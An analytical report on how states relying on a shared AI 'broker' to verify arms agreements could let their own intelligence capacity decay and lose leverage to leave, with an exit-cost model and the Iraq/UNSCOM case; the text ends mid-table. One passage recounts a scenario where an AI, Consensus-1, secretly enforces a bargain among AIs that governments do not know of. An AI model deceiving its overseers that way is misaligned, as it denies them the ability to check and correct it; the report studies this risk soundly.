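# Loss of national verification capacity and the cost of leaving an AI broker

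## What an AI broker would do and how states check one another now

States that sign an arms agreement need a way to check whether the other parties are keeping it. This is called verification, and for decades states have done it with satellites, intercepted signals and visiting inspectors. Some researchers and officials now want to give part of the job to an AI system that rival states would share. The worry is that states might come to depend on the system and let their own intelligence and inspection services decline. Leaving could then become so difficult that nobody would believe a threat to leave, and states would no longer be able to hold the system accountable.

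Suppose two rivals agree to limit the size of the AI systems they train. Neither will let the other's inspectors read its servers, so they build an AI system together, open their data centres to it and accept its reports. It works well, and over the next ten years both governments move their analysts to other jobs because the reports keep arriving and cost less. Then officials in one capital notice that the system flags their facilities far more often than the rival's, and they suspect bias. They can complain to whatever board oversees the system, though nearly all their evidence would come from the system itself. They can run their own check, if they still have the people and the instruments. Or they can threaten to leave, which will sway the rival only if they could bear the consequences of leaving.

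Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* describes how this kind of bias could arise without tampering under the treaty that bans biological weapons. Of the 113 states that submitted yearly reports on their biological activities, 74 kept them restricted. A system trained only on the public reports would focus its scrutiny on the minority of states that had chosen to be open.

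### The broker's tasks

In this report, an AI broker is an AI system that several rival states jointly use to monitor a deal, and perhaps to propose terms or settle disputes. It is one kind of shared monitor, which is any body or system, human or AI, that checks compliance for several states.

A full broker would do four jobs: collect data, judge compliance, propose terms and settle disputes. The research group Forethought has sketched a tool for each in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*. For monitoring, two organisations jointly hire an AI auditor and give it specific questions. The auditor reads all of one side's data, asks for whatever seems to be missing, and reports to both sides its conclusions and its assessment of how reliable its access was. The operators then delete the data. For bargaining, an AI delegate represents each party, and a neutral mediating system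 hears private information from both and looks for a deal they would both accept. For disputes, an AI adjudicator gathers records, interviews the parties and gives a reasoned ruling, which they can pay to appeal to humans.

Much of an AI broker's appeal is that it could keep secret what it learns during an inspection, whereas a human inspector who has walked through a weapons laboratory can't be made to forget what he saw. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new verification tools could make AI governance credible without forcing states or firms to reveal their secrets.

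Fictional scenarios have gone further. In AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress, two powers design a superintelligent system bound to obey their treaty, then let it replace the systems each had before. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* retells the same period with more companies in the race. In that version, an AI called Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips and enforces an arms control treaty. It also enforces a secret bargain among the AIs that designed it, which most of the governments relying on it know nothing about. The story illustrates a broker that its users cannot independently check, though it is not evidence that this will happen.

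No AI broker exists. The closest thing to an official proposal came in September 2025, when President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would help enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust." Russia quickly called the idea "brilliant" (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), so at least two rivals have shown some public interest. But The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) reports that the American delegation brought no working paper to the treaty meetings in Geneva that December, and that the officials at its lunchtime side event barely discussed verification.

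There are also technical obstacles. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought a mutually trusted AI system would be very useful for checking complex claims, but only if AI technology developed favourably. Forethought thinks neither the security needed for high-stakes negotiation nor the neutrality needed for full arbitration is attainable today. More capable AI would not be enough, because each state must also be confident that the system is running the code both sides approved, on hardware the other side has not altered. *If you can't trust, then verify* notes that decades of arms control talks between Washington and Moscow never produced a chip design that both trusted.

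Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *Verification for International AI Governance*, finding that states could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of their schemes includes a data centre that all parties have checked and that can process sensitive data without revealing it, which is roughly the kind of facility an AI broker would need.

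### Satellites, visitors and secretariats

At present a state has three ways to check on another. It can watch from outside the other's territory with satellites, sensors and signals interception, known as national technical means. It can also send its own inspectors, or leave inspections to an international body.

For thirteen years, American inspectors stationed at a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) contrasts that arrangement with the work of two international bodies. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) fields about 100 international civil servants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out some 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300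 facilities. The IAEA's main task is safeguards, the accounting and inspection that show civil nuclear material is not going into weapons.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 verification mechanisms in treaties from 1959 to 2015 and found that in treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. In treaties among many states, international inspectors carried out the verification in about 47% of cases, partly because hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate and partly because a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political. Using the same data, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Watches?* that institutional bodies carried out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications, which follow an accusation.

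These figures suggest that a broker between two rivals would be unusual. Pairs of states have almost always done their own checking, and they have protected their right to do so. All ten clauses in the database that forbid interference with national technical means are in bilateral treaties. A broker would give something like an international secretariat the work that rivals' own inspectors have done, such as the Americans who monitored a Russian factory gate.

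The three ways of checking also supply one another with information. A panel of government experts that reported to the United Nations (2007) noted that states had passed satellite imagery and other data to the IAEA, the OPCW and the UN inspectors in Iraq. A shared monitor can therefore depend on the national services it might seem to make unnecessary, and it loses some of its information if those services shrink.

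The older methods have a good record. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) examined the strongest widely used verification systems for three kinds of nuclear treaty (nonproliferation treaties, treaties between two powers, and test bans) and found no known major failures, though a violation that nobody caught would not appear in the record. Still, states have a working alternative to a broker, at least for missiles and nuclear tests.

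### Ten ways to check an AI agreement

The alternatives are less mature for AI. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods for detecting unauthorised training runs and data centres that break agreed limits. It sorts the methods by whose cooperation each one needs.

| Group | Method | How a violator might evade it |
|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Remote sensing of buildings and heat | Build underground; pump heat into a lake or the sea |
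| | Whistleblowers | Tighten secrecy; keep the staff small |
| | Energy monitoring | Mask the power use; build inside a power plant |
| | Customs data | Make chips at home; use older chips |
| | Financial intelligence | Buy through shell companies |
| Access-dependent | Data centre inspections | Hide hardware; doctor the logs |
| | Chip factory inspections | Hide production capacity |
| | AI developer inspections | Hide code; move the work to an unregistered organisation |
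| Hardware-dependent | Chip location tracking | Alter the chip; fake its location |
| | Automatic reporting by chips | Alter the chip's built-in software; spread training over many sites |

A state can use the five national technical means on its own. Inspections require the consent of the state under suspicion, and the chip-based methods require an agreement that includes the main hardware manufacturers.

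States that verify alone are in very unequal positions. A government that exports advanced chips, or whose ports handle them, holds customs records that other governments would have to ask for or steal. Monitoring energy use from outside a country requires getting grid data by espionage. The more direct method is to put measuring devices on the grid, which a suspected state would be unlikely to accept. A small country might be able to make useful use of only one or two of the five methods.

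Even a great power can detect only some of another state's AI activity from outside. It can probably locate the large AI data centres, and If Anyone Builds It's *Article V Chip Consolidation*, a commentary on a draft treaty, assumes that intelligence agencies already know where they are. Hidden data centres are harder to find. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for them, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. A satellite image of a warm building does not reveal which program is running inside, and Wasil and colleagues concede that national technical means do poorly against violations that happen in software.

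A state that left an AI broker would lose access to some information however well it had maintained its own services, because the broker had been inside buildings that the state had never entered. The argument about dependence concerns a further loss, of abilities the state once had and let go. The two losses are easy to confuse when a government complains that leaving would do it too much harm, but the state could have prevented only the second by spending more on its own services.

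Wasil and colleagues' access-dependent group also allows for either national or international inspectors. A state that sends its own engineers to inspect a data centre trains them in the process. It loses that training if a broker's software does the inspection and the state receives only a report.

### What a state can lose

National verification capacity is a state's own ability to collect, analyse and judge evidence about whether others comply. The UN panel similarly described verification as collecting, collating and analysing information to reach a judgement. National capacity has three parts.

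Collection is the gathering of raw evidence through satellites, intercepts, informants and inspectors. Analysis is the skill of working out what the evidence means, for instance whether a building's power use fits the declared number of chips. Judgement is the ability to conclude that another state has cheated, and the credibility to convince allies, neutral governments and the public at home. The panel held that even where an international body verifies compliance, "ultimate responsibility for making compliance assessments rests with States parties." If members simply accepted a broker's verdicts, the broker would take over that responsibility in practice, whatever the treaty's terms. The Georgetown article would avoid this by keeping AI as a support tool that never rules on compliance.

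Each part can decay while the others remain intact. A government might keep its satellites in orbit but lose the analysts who can read the images, and for AI this seems the most likely weakness. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, against $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers in frontier AI development. National agencies that recruit from the same market would struggle to keep such people, especially if a broker seemed to be doing their work. A government might instead keep good analysts but lose collection, because the treaty moved all site visits to the broker and its own inspectors stopped travelling. Or it might keep both and lose its standing. If its ministers have cited the broker's reports for ten years and never published a finding of their own, their first independent accusation will look like an excuse when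 it contradicts the broker's verdict.

The parts probably also differ in rebuild time, meaning how long a state needs to restore a lost capacity to a usable level. A government can regain some collection quickly by buying satellite images with sub-metre detail from commercial firms, but it cannot buy a reputation for being right.

The largest powers, at least, have considerable verification capacity to lose. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) credits the main states with "deep expertise" in monitoring adversaries after decades of arms control negotiations. Many smaller states never had much capacity, and a broker might be their first decent source of information. The UN panel made the same argument for cooperative verification in general, saying it was most useful to states with limited means of their own.

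### The claim in four steps

The worry about dependence is a chain of four claims.

1. Reliance leads to decay. A state that gets good reports from the broker spends less on its own collection and analysis, and gets out of practice at judging for itself.
2. Decay raises the exit cost, which is the one-off loss a state bears in leaving, including the period when it sees less than before. It also worsens the state's outside option: what it would have if it relied on itself or on others.
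3. A high exit cost makes the threat to leave hollow. An exit threat is credible when others believe it, because carrying it out would be better for the state than staying.
4. Without that threat the broker is less accountable. The state still has what the economist Albert Hirschman called voice, meaning complaint, argument or a vote from inside, but those who run the broker can ignore it at less risk.

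Any step in this argument could fail. States might keep their services busy by supplying the broker with data, as they have supplied human inspectorates. Allies might provide the verification capacity that a departing state lacks. A government angry enough might leave even if the consequences were ruinous, and a rival that expected this would take the threat seriously. A broker might also stay honest because its members can inspect its code or outvote its managers, even if none of them ever threatens to leave.

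No AI broker exists to observe, so the evidence has to come from cases that resemble one in some respect. Studies of professionals who work with AI bear on whether skills decay. Britain's departure from the Euratom nuclear inspectorate and the 2025 cut in American intelligence to Ukraine bear on the cost of losing a shared source. Threats to leave the IAEA bear on whether such threats have any influence. The UN inspections in Iraq and the nuclear treaties under which states kept their own means of checking bear on how national services work alongside a shared monitor.

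## How losing its own capacity could cost a state its leverage

The argument that a state loses bargaining power by giving up its own inspectors and analysts comes mostly from economics. Albert Hirschman explained why complaints count for more when the complainer could leave, and how a country can come to depend on a partner it cannot replace. Oliver Williamson explained how a buyer who starts with plenty of choice can end up with almost none.

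### Exit, influence and lock-in

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman asked what stops a firm, a school or a political party from getting steadily worse. Dissatisfied people can leave (exit) or complain (voice). Managers listen harder to a complaint from someone who could go elsewhere, so the possibility of exit strengthens voice even if nobody leaves. But Hirschman also argued that easy exit can reduce complaints, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to go. And where exit is nearly impossible, as in a family or a state, people may put more effort into voice because they have no other option.

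Gehlbach, in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, modelled the idea using game theory. Members lose something by leaving, and the organisation's leaders can prevent departures by choosing a suitable policy. Members with a say in policy get a share of what both sides gain by avoiding a break. It follows that leaders need to offer members without a say only enough to keep them, which is less when those members have worse alternatives.

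Hirschman had studied a harsher version of the problem twenty-five years earlier. *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) described how Nazi Germany drew the smaller economies of south-eastern Europe into trade that they could not easily replace. Hirschman used the term "influence effect" for the power a government has over a trading partner that would suffer if it cut off trade. Eichengreen recounts in *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945* that the book received almost no notice at first but has since become a founding text for the study of trade as a weapon.

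The size of the influence effect depends on how much the partner gains from the trade, how long and painful it would be to adjust to losing it, and how strong the domestic groups that depend on it have become. The same factors apply to an AI broker. A member state gains from good reports, would need years to replace them, and over time acquires officials and contractors whose job is to handle them. Those officials would advise against leaving, perhaps sincerely.

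UBS's *Oliver Williamson*, a profile of the economist, gives an example from Oliver Hart, who built on Williamson's work. A coal mine cannot move, but many power companies could build a plant beside it, so at first the companies compete for the site. Once one has built, the mine and the plant have mainly each other to bargain with. Williamson called this change the fundamental transformation.

Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, traced the change to investments that lose value in any other use. Some, like the plant, are obvious at the outset. Others build up during the contract, as when staff learn on the job with one particular partner. Analysts who spend eight years reading one broker's reports acquire this second kind of skill, which would be worth little if their government left. Williamson cited more than 800 empirical tests of the theory by 2006, which broadly supported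 it. Nearly all the evidence concerns firms, though, and a state becomes stuck with a broker largely because it let its own verification capacity go, rather than because of something it built, as the power company did.

Firms can also correct an outsourcing mistake by buying the supplier, but states cannot buy back a verification service because none is for sale. Boeing bought out the supplier to which it had outsourced the specialised fuselage work for its 787 airliner, a decision Williamson judged its most serious outsourcing error on that aircraft.

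Writers on AI have made similar arguments about society as a whole. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a loop in which AI-run operations set a pace that only more AI can match, people lose the skills they would need to take back control, and switching the AI off stops being a realistic option. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that a body can keep full legal authority over a system and physical access to it, yet lose any workable alternative. A treaty might therefore give every member the right to leave a broker when none could do so in practice. Both works rely on plausible reasoning and offer no measurements. How far states would lose the ability to leave depends on quantities that a simple model can at least set out.

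### A small model

Let a state's verification capacity start at 1, meaning a service in full working order, and shrink by a fixed share each year unless the government pays to maintain it. Four other quantities matter:

- *S* is the yearly advantage of an honest broker over going alone with a full service.
- *b* is the yearly loss that a biased broker causes the state, for instance by accusing it falsely or by going easy on its rival.
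- *X* is the one-off exit cost.
- *r* is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which a government marks down future gains and losses.

The units can be anything that lets a government add money and security together.

A state that stays gets *S* − *b* every year. A fixed yearly sum that continues forever is worth that sum divided by *r* today, so staying is worth (*S* − *b*)/*r*. A state that leaves pays *X* and from then on gets nothing extra, since going alone is the baseline. Staying is the better choice whenever (*S* − *b*)/*r* is greater than −*X*, which rearranges to:

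*b* < *S* + *rX*

The state will tolerate any bias below that threshold. The first term on the right, *S*, reflects how much bias the state will accept because the broker's service is good, including its access to places the state could never enter. The term *rX* is lock-in, the additional bias the state will accept each year because leaving would mean rebuilding the verification capacity it lost.

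If the bias *b* is smaller than *S*, the state loses part of what it gains by cooperating but is still better off than it would be alone with its old service. Once *b* passes *S*, the state is worse off every year than if it had never joined, yet it stays until *b* reaches *S* + *rX*. The worry about dependence concerns bias between these two points.

### An invented example

Every number in this example is made up. Suppose a government joins a broker and stops replacing the analysts and inspectors who leave, so that staff fall by 15% a year. After eight years 27% remain. The government then quits the broker and rebuilds at a steady pace over five years. Its missing capacity falls from 73% to zero, averaging about 36% over the five years. That adds up to 1.8 blind years, where a blind year is a year with no capacity. If the state loses 10 units per blind year, *X* is about 18.

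The table repeats the calculation for other lengths of reliance, with five years of rebuilding each time.

| Years of reliance | Capacity left | Blind years after leaving | Exit cost *X* | *rX* at *r* = 5% | *rX* at *r* = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72% | 0.7 | 7 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 52% | 1.2 | 12 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 27% | 1.8 | 18 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| 16 | 7% | 2.3 | 23 | 1.2 | 5.8 |

The discount rate greatly affects how much loss a government will tolerate before leaving the broker. At 5%, a government values a benefit five years away at 78% of the same benefit today. At 25%, it values it at about a third, roughly as a cabinet might if it doubted it would survive the next election. Leaving makes things worse before it makes them better, so a government with a higher discount rate is easier for the broker to keep. If *S* is 3, a government with a 5% rate will tolerate a yearly loss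 of up to 3.9 after eight years, and one with a 25% rate will tolerate up to 7.5.

That comparison slightly overstates the gap because it doesn't discount the later blind years. Discounting them too lowers 4.5 to about 3.1 and 0.9 to about 0.8, which still leaves the impatient government much easier to hold.

Much of the lock-in also arrives early. Under these assumptions, even a state that lost all its verification capacity would face only 2.5 blind years, and it would reach half that maximum after little more than four years. By then the members might have seen only a handful of disputed verdicts, too few to tell whether the broker was fair.

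The result is sensitive to guesses that nobody can make well. Rebuilding may not be steady. If recruits needed two years of training before they were useful, and capacity then recovered over the remaining three, *X* would rise from 18 to about 25. The loss from a blind year matters even more. If a rival could build something decisive undetected, 100 units might be a better guess than 10, and every figure for *X* and *rX* would be ten times larger. One of the few measured exit costs comes from Britain's departure from the Euratom inspectorate, where the stakes were much lower.

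### Why a finance ministry would cut the service

Maintaining the service also costs money. Suppose that filling the posts the government let lapse would have cost 2 units a year. The gain in leverage is that the broker's operators could no longer add the extra bias *rX* undetected. Preventing that bias is worth 4.5 units to the impatient government, so the service seems well worth its cost. It is worth only 0.9 to the patient government, so leverage alone would not justify the full payroll even if the operators were certain to exploit all the slack.

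A finance ministry would also multiply the benefit by the probability that the broker is biased. If it assumes the broker is honest, that probability is zero, so the expected benefit is zero and no salary bill is justified. A ministry that allowed a 10% chance of bias would still cut the posts, since a tenth of 4.5 is 0.45. The impatient government would need to put the chance above 44% for the posts to be worth funding.

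The ministry treats the chance of bias as fixed, but its own cuts may raise it. Operators who know that a member can't leave have less reason to correct an error that hurts it, or to resist pressure from another member. The ministry's service may be part of the reason the broker has behaved well, even though that good behaviour made the service look unnecessary. This is easy to miss in a budget round, where the ministry has a figure for the salaries but none for *rX*.

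A state could hold its exit cost down without keeping everyone on the payroll. In the model, *X* is proportional to rebuild time, so a state that could rebuild in two and a half years would face half the exit cost. A training school, a reserve of former inspectors and an up-to-date plan for taking the work back might achieve that for much less than 2 units a year. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends similar measures for AI in general: independent fallback systems, retained expertise and tested transition procedures.

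Spending on verification may still fail to keep pace with the work. If the loop in *Superintelligence Strategy* applied to verification, the volume of data and the methods of concealment would grow until only something like the broker could handle them. A service that kept all its analysts would then still lose capacity relative to the work.

### Not knowing when to complain

So far we have assumed that the state knows how large *b* is. It would learn this mainly by checking some of the broker's verdicts itself, and that ability decays along with the rest of its verification capacity.

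Suppose the state actually loses 8 units a year to the broker's bias. This is above 7.5, so even the impatient government in the example would leave if it knew. But it has no evidence of its own, and thinks there is a one in five chance that the broker is this biased and a four in five chance that it is honest. Its expected loss is therefore 1.6 units a year, which is below *S*, so it would stay even if the exit cost were zero.

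Losing its own capacity also weakens a state's voice. A member that says the broker flags its data centres too often has to show that the flagged sites were compliant and that its rival's similar sites were not flagged, and it can hardly do that from the broker's files alone. A suspicious government that cannot check for itself might also denounce or abandon a broker that was treating it fairly, and the other members would have no good way to reassure it.

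Checking the broker's verdicts takes far less capacity than replacing the broker would. Suppose the broker wrongly rules against a state in 5% of its cases. If the state picks 45 verdicts at random and investigates each one properly, it has a 90% chance of finding at least one error. A small team could do this, but one error does not prove bias. To show a pattern, the team would need a larger sample that includes verdicts on the rival. It would also need evidence from outside the broker, because reworking the broker's own data can reveal a bad inference but not a tampered sensor.

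A government with little money should probably fund the small audit team first. The team would let the state back its complaints with evidence again, which is useful at any level of *X*, but would do little to strengthen its threat to leave.

### Who pays to check the broker

A broker with many members has a further problem, because a good check on it benefits everyone who relies on it, including members that don't pay for the check. If there are ten members and an audit costs 2 units a year, each might gain 0.5 from the assurance that the broker works. Together they would gain 5, but a member that paid for the audit alone would lose 1.5, so each waits for another to pay. Economists call this free riding, and it can leave a broker unchecked even when every member wants a check.

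Free riding is worst for errors that harm all members alike, such as a method that overlooks a certain kind of hidden data centre. Bias, by contrast, harms some members and benefits others. If the broker leans toward one of two rivals, the other has a strong reason to pay for its own audit and no reason to expect help. Free riding is then more likely among allies, because one good audit could serve them all.

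The largest ally would often pay for the audit because it has the most at stake, and the smaller allies would rely on its findings. This makes it easier for the smaller allies to leave a broker, since they can fall back on the largest one. It also gives the largest ally a good deal of influence over them, of the kind Hirschman described in 1945.

Members could instead fund a joint audit office. That would spread the cost, but the office would be another shared monitor that somebody would need to check. A more promising option is for each state to audit a different part of the broker and publish the results. Rivals would discount one another's findings, so the parts would need to overlap.

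### Who would lose if a state left

A threat to leave can influence only people who would mind the departure. Hirschman's 1970 book describes how Nigeria's railway ran badly in the 1960s even though trucks were competing for its freight. Its managers hardly minded when dissatisfied shippers moved to the trucks, because public money covered the lost revenue. The railway did not improve, both because of that funding and because the shippers who might have complained loudest had gone.

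*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) similarly argues that states serve their people because they need them as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and can ignore them more. By the same reasoning, an AI broker that has guaranteed funding and doesn't need any particular member might carry on unchanged after one left. The software may have no stake in membership at all, in which case a credible threat to leave would give a state no leverage, even if it could leave at no cost.

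People still run the broker, or at least oversee it, and their budgets, careers and reputations could suffer if a state leaves. The rival may have more to lose than they do, and if it values the deal, it has reason to press the operators to fix whatever is driving the other side out. Threats to leave the International Atomic Energy Agency offer some evidence of how staff and other members respond. The founders of a broker could also give the operators a larger stake by tying their funding to membership, though operators who depended on subscriptions might try hardest to please whichever member paid the most.

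The objection narrows the argument. Losing capacity reduces a state's leverage only over people who had something to fear from its departure. A small state in a large agreement may have had no leverage of this kind, in which case its threat to leave would have been weak even before it cut any posts.

### When one departure ends the deal

A great power is in a different position because if either of two rivals leaves, the agreement ends and the other loses everything it gave them. The threat to leave is therefore frightening however badly the leaver's own services have decayed.

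Losing its own capacity also means that a state would hurt itself more by carrying out a threat to leave. Let *D* be the yearly value to the state of the limits that the deal places on its rival. If leaving ends the deal, the state loses *D* as well, and the bias it will tolerate rises to *S* + *D* + *rX*. With *D* at 10, the patient government from the example would tolerate a yearly loss of 13.9 before leaving. The rival can calculate this too, so the threat is harder to believe, even though carrying it out would do more damage.

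Governments can get around this by taking smaller steps that each raise the risk of collapse, such as delaying inspections or withholding a payment, and leaving the rival unsure where they will stop. Retaining its own verification capacity also helps a state do this. A year without monitoring is more dangerous once the rival is free of the limits, so a state that can still monitor its rival has much less to fear from a breakdown than one that cannot.

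A state has leverage over a rival when ending their arrangement would hurt it less than it would hurt the rival, as Hirschman argued in 1945. If both let their services decay at the same rate, neither gains leverage over the other, though both become more exposed to the people who run the broker. If one quietly keeps its service going, only that state can threaten to leave. Each side knows this and would suspect the other of doing it, which is a strong reason to doubt that great powers would let their services decay at all. This reason applies much less to states with no particular rival inside the agreement.

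Hirschman later thought his 1945 book had relied too heavily on asymmetry. In *Beyond asymmetry* (1978), he argued that dependence tends to provoke a reaction, because the weaker country thinks constantly about its dependence and works to escape it while the stronger one attends to other matters. A state that felt trapped by a broker might likewise start rebuilding its verification capacity years before it said anything about leaving. This seems right for a government that knows the broker is treating it badly, but it is less reassuring about a government that has lost the means to find out.

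### When high exit costs are useful

A treaty that any party can easily leave is not worth much. Governments sign arms agreements partly to bind their successors, and a rival will accept limits more readily if it expects the other side to stay. Meyer, in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* (2010), treats exit costs as something that makes legal rules stable. If a broker made withdrawal harder, it might preserve a deal that would otherwise collapse at the first change of government. The lock-in term in the model would then be a benefit, which a state would get in exchange for tolerating extra bias.

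Meyer also shows that a state that expects to grow stronger gives up more than others by tying itself to today's terms. Before it joins, it will often ask for either a larger share of the benefits or an easier way out, such as a withdrawal clause or an end date. A country catching up quickly in AI would probably bargain the same way over a broker.

Those bargains cover the exit costs that negotiators can see. Williamson thought that people who make contracts can usually look ahead and protect themselves, and diplomats certainly could, for example by demanding an audit right or a minimum number of inspectors for each side. But a state's verification capacity decays after the signing, through hiring freezes that no other party has to approve. A state that negotiated an easy withdrawal clause can then be unable to use it. The harm is also greatest for whichever government trusted the broker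 most.

Letting national verification capacity decay is also a poor way to stabilise an agreement because, although it deters withdrawal, it makes cheating easier. A member that can no longer verify compliance itself is a better target for a rival that has learned to fool the broker.

States that want high exit costs can create them on purpose. Williamson lists devices that firms use to make their commitments believable, including auditing, private dispute settlement and the commercial equivalent of exchanging hostages. Two rival states could each lodge a deposit of 18 units and forfeit it on leaving the broker. In the model, this deters withdrawal exactly as much as eight years of decay in verification capacity, but lets both governments keep their analysts.

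A deposit would protect a biased broker as much as decay does, since *rX* is the same whatever *X* consists of. The parties could weaken this protection by agreeing to return the money if an independent panel found the broker biased. The panel would need evidence independent of the broker, and most of it would have to come from the members' own services.

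## American intelligence and the UN inspectors in Iraq, 1991 to 2003

Such a panel would get little help from members that had let their own services weaken while the broker did the checking. The best-documented case of a government letting this happen is American intelligence on Iraq. From 1991 to 1998, the United States learned most of what it knew about Iraqi weapons from UN inspectors. When they left, it had few sources of its own. In 2002, its agencies reported with confidence that Iraq had weapons that did not exist.

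The inspectors belonged to the UN Special Commission, or UNSCOM, which the Security Council created after the 1991 Gulf War to find and destroy Iraq's chemical weapons, biological weapons and longer-range missiles. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. UNSCOM was a shared monitor, but it inspected a defeated country for the benefit of others. Nobody inspected the United States, and it never needed to threaten to leave UNSCOM. The case is therefore good evidence on whether relying on a shared monitor erodes a country's own verification capacity, but only indirect evidence on how that loss affects its bargaining power.

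### What the inspectors replaced

Before the 1991 war, the United States used every kind of intelligence source in a broad effort against Iraqi weapons. Senior officials who managed American collection told investigators for the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) that after the war, most of what the agencies knew about the weapons came from the UN inspections or from work done to support them. They said the agencies didn't pursue the weapons programmes aggressively on their own, and used most of their Iraq resources to support American military operations, help the inspectors and watch for signs of an attack.

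David Kay, a former UN inspector who later led the CIA's search for weapons in occupied Iraq, described the inspectors' appeal to the agency in an interview reprinted in the Congressional Record's *Hussein's Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004). "Unscom was like crack cocaine for the C.I.A.," he said, explaining that if the agency noticed something odd on a satellite image, it could direct the inspectors to look.

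Governments also passed information to the inspectors. Ellen Laipson, vice chair of the National Intelligence Council from 1997 to 2002, wrote in the Arms Control Association's *The Robb-Silberman Report, Intelligence, and Nonproliferation* that UNSCOM at first relied heavily on leads from member states, almost certainly the United States above all. Over time the inspectors came to know more about Iraq than any government did. Supplying UNSCOM presumably kept American satellites and image analysts busy, but it didn't give the United States its own spies inside the weapons programmes.

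The deputy head of the CIA division that recruited sources on weapons programmes told Senate investigators that recruiting had been less intense when a full complement of inspectors was in Iraq than it later became. The committee concluded (Conclusion 77) that the agencies had relied too heavily on UN information and had not built up enough collection of their own to supplement the inspectors' work or replace it after they left.

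The intelligence effort that the United States gave up had not been especially good. *Case Study* (2005), the Iraq chapter of the report by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman's presidential commission, reviews its record. In November 1990 the agencies thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before the late 1990s, but after the war they learned that it had been much closer. They also estimated that Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agent, when it had made 30,165. Iraq admitted to its biological weapons programme only in 1995, after UNSCOM confronted it with evidence of suspicious imports and after the defection of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had helped run the weapons programmes.

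The United States came to depend on the UN inspectors, who were finding things its own intelligence services had missed. This was sensible while the inspectors were in Iraq, much as it would be sensible to trust an AI broker that kept giving good reports.

### How long the rebuilding took

The inspectors left in December 1998, after Saddam had kept them from doing their work. The American agencies had foreseen the danger, and in September the National Intelligence Council had noted how limited American collection on Iraq was. But little changed, and a senior policymaker told the Robb-Silberman commission that the agencies were "running on fumes" after 1998.

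After 1998, the CIA had no sources of its own in Iraq reporting on weapons programmes. An officer who took up his post in 2001 found four Iraqi sources, all reporting on other subjects. A manager in the CIA's clandestine service told the Senate committee that until September 2001 "fewer than half a dozen" people were at times working on Iraq.

Recovery began in 2000, when the agencies set up a small centre to study their hardest collection problems, starting with Iraqi weapons. That June, the centre recommended new ways of using human sources, intercepts, satellites and technical sensors. In September 2001 the director of central intelligence created a task force to recruit sources on the weapons programmes, and from late summer 2002 the CIA increased its efforts further.

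The number of reports from human sources rose sharply. Human sources produced only 90 reports in 2000, and the sources the CIA recruited after setting up the task force produced more than 400. The committee did not give the period for the second figure, but if it was the eighteen months before the invasion of March 2003, the yearly rate roughly tripled.

Despite what the deputy division head called an intense recruitment campaign, the CIA was "never able to gain direct access" to the weapons programmes. CIA officials also told the committee that the sources they had in place by March 2003 provided nothing on biological, chemical or nuclear programmes. Technical sensors produced over 1,000 reports between June 2000 and January 2003, but the Robb-Silberman commission found that none definitively indicated weapons activity.

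These dates allow a rough estimate of how long rebuilding takes. The collection study came 18 months after the inspectors left, the task force 33 months after, and the invasion 51 months after. The number of CIA reports recovered within a year or two of the agency making a serious effort, but its access to the weapons programmes had not recovered after more than four years. Four years is therefore a minimum for rebuilding human sources in a closed weapons programme, and the case gives no maximum. The lock-in model's example assumed a steady recovery over five years, which looks optimistic for this kind of collection.

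Even the minimum calls for caution. The published record does not show that the United States had spies inside the weapons programmes in 1990, so it may have spent part of those four years building a capacity it had never had. At least the first 18 months were a delay that a government with a plan ready could have avoided. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for the weapons, found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no significant chemical or biological stocks, so even a well-placed spy could only have reported that very little was going on. Several human sources did say before the war that Iraq had no such weapons, but intelligence officers took this for disinformation.

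Rebuilding also caused a mistake. Satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites more than doubled from 2001 to 2002, partly because of the June 2000 study. The analysts didn't know how much it had grown, and when they saw more activity at Iraqi ammunition depots, they concluded that Iraq was moving more chemical weapons. The Robb-Silberman commission thought that much of the apparent increase might have come from taking more pictures. An analyst who had worked on the study told the Senate committee that regular contact with the collectors let analysts guard against this kind of error, but it evidently didn't prevent the error with satellite images.

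The people collecting information weren't checking whether the weapons were gone. The Senate committee reviewed the official lists of questions that guided collection from human sources on Iraqi weapons in the years before the war. The officials who wrote them had assumed in every list that Iraq had active programmes, and never included the question of whether it did.

### From "could have" to "has"

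In October 2002 the agencies set out their joint view in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of assessment. The Robb-Silberman commission traced how their judgements had changed over the previous twelve years.

| Date | Main sources | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Broad American collection | No weapon likely before the late 1990s | Perhaps up to 1,000 litres of agent |
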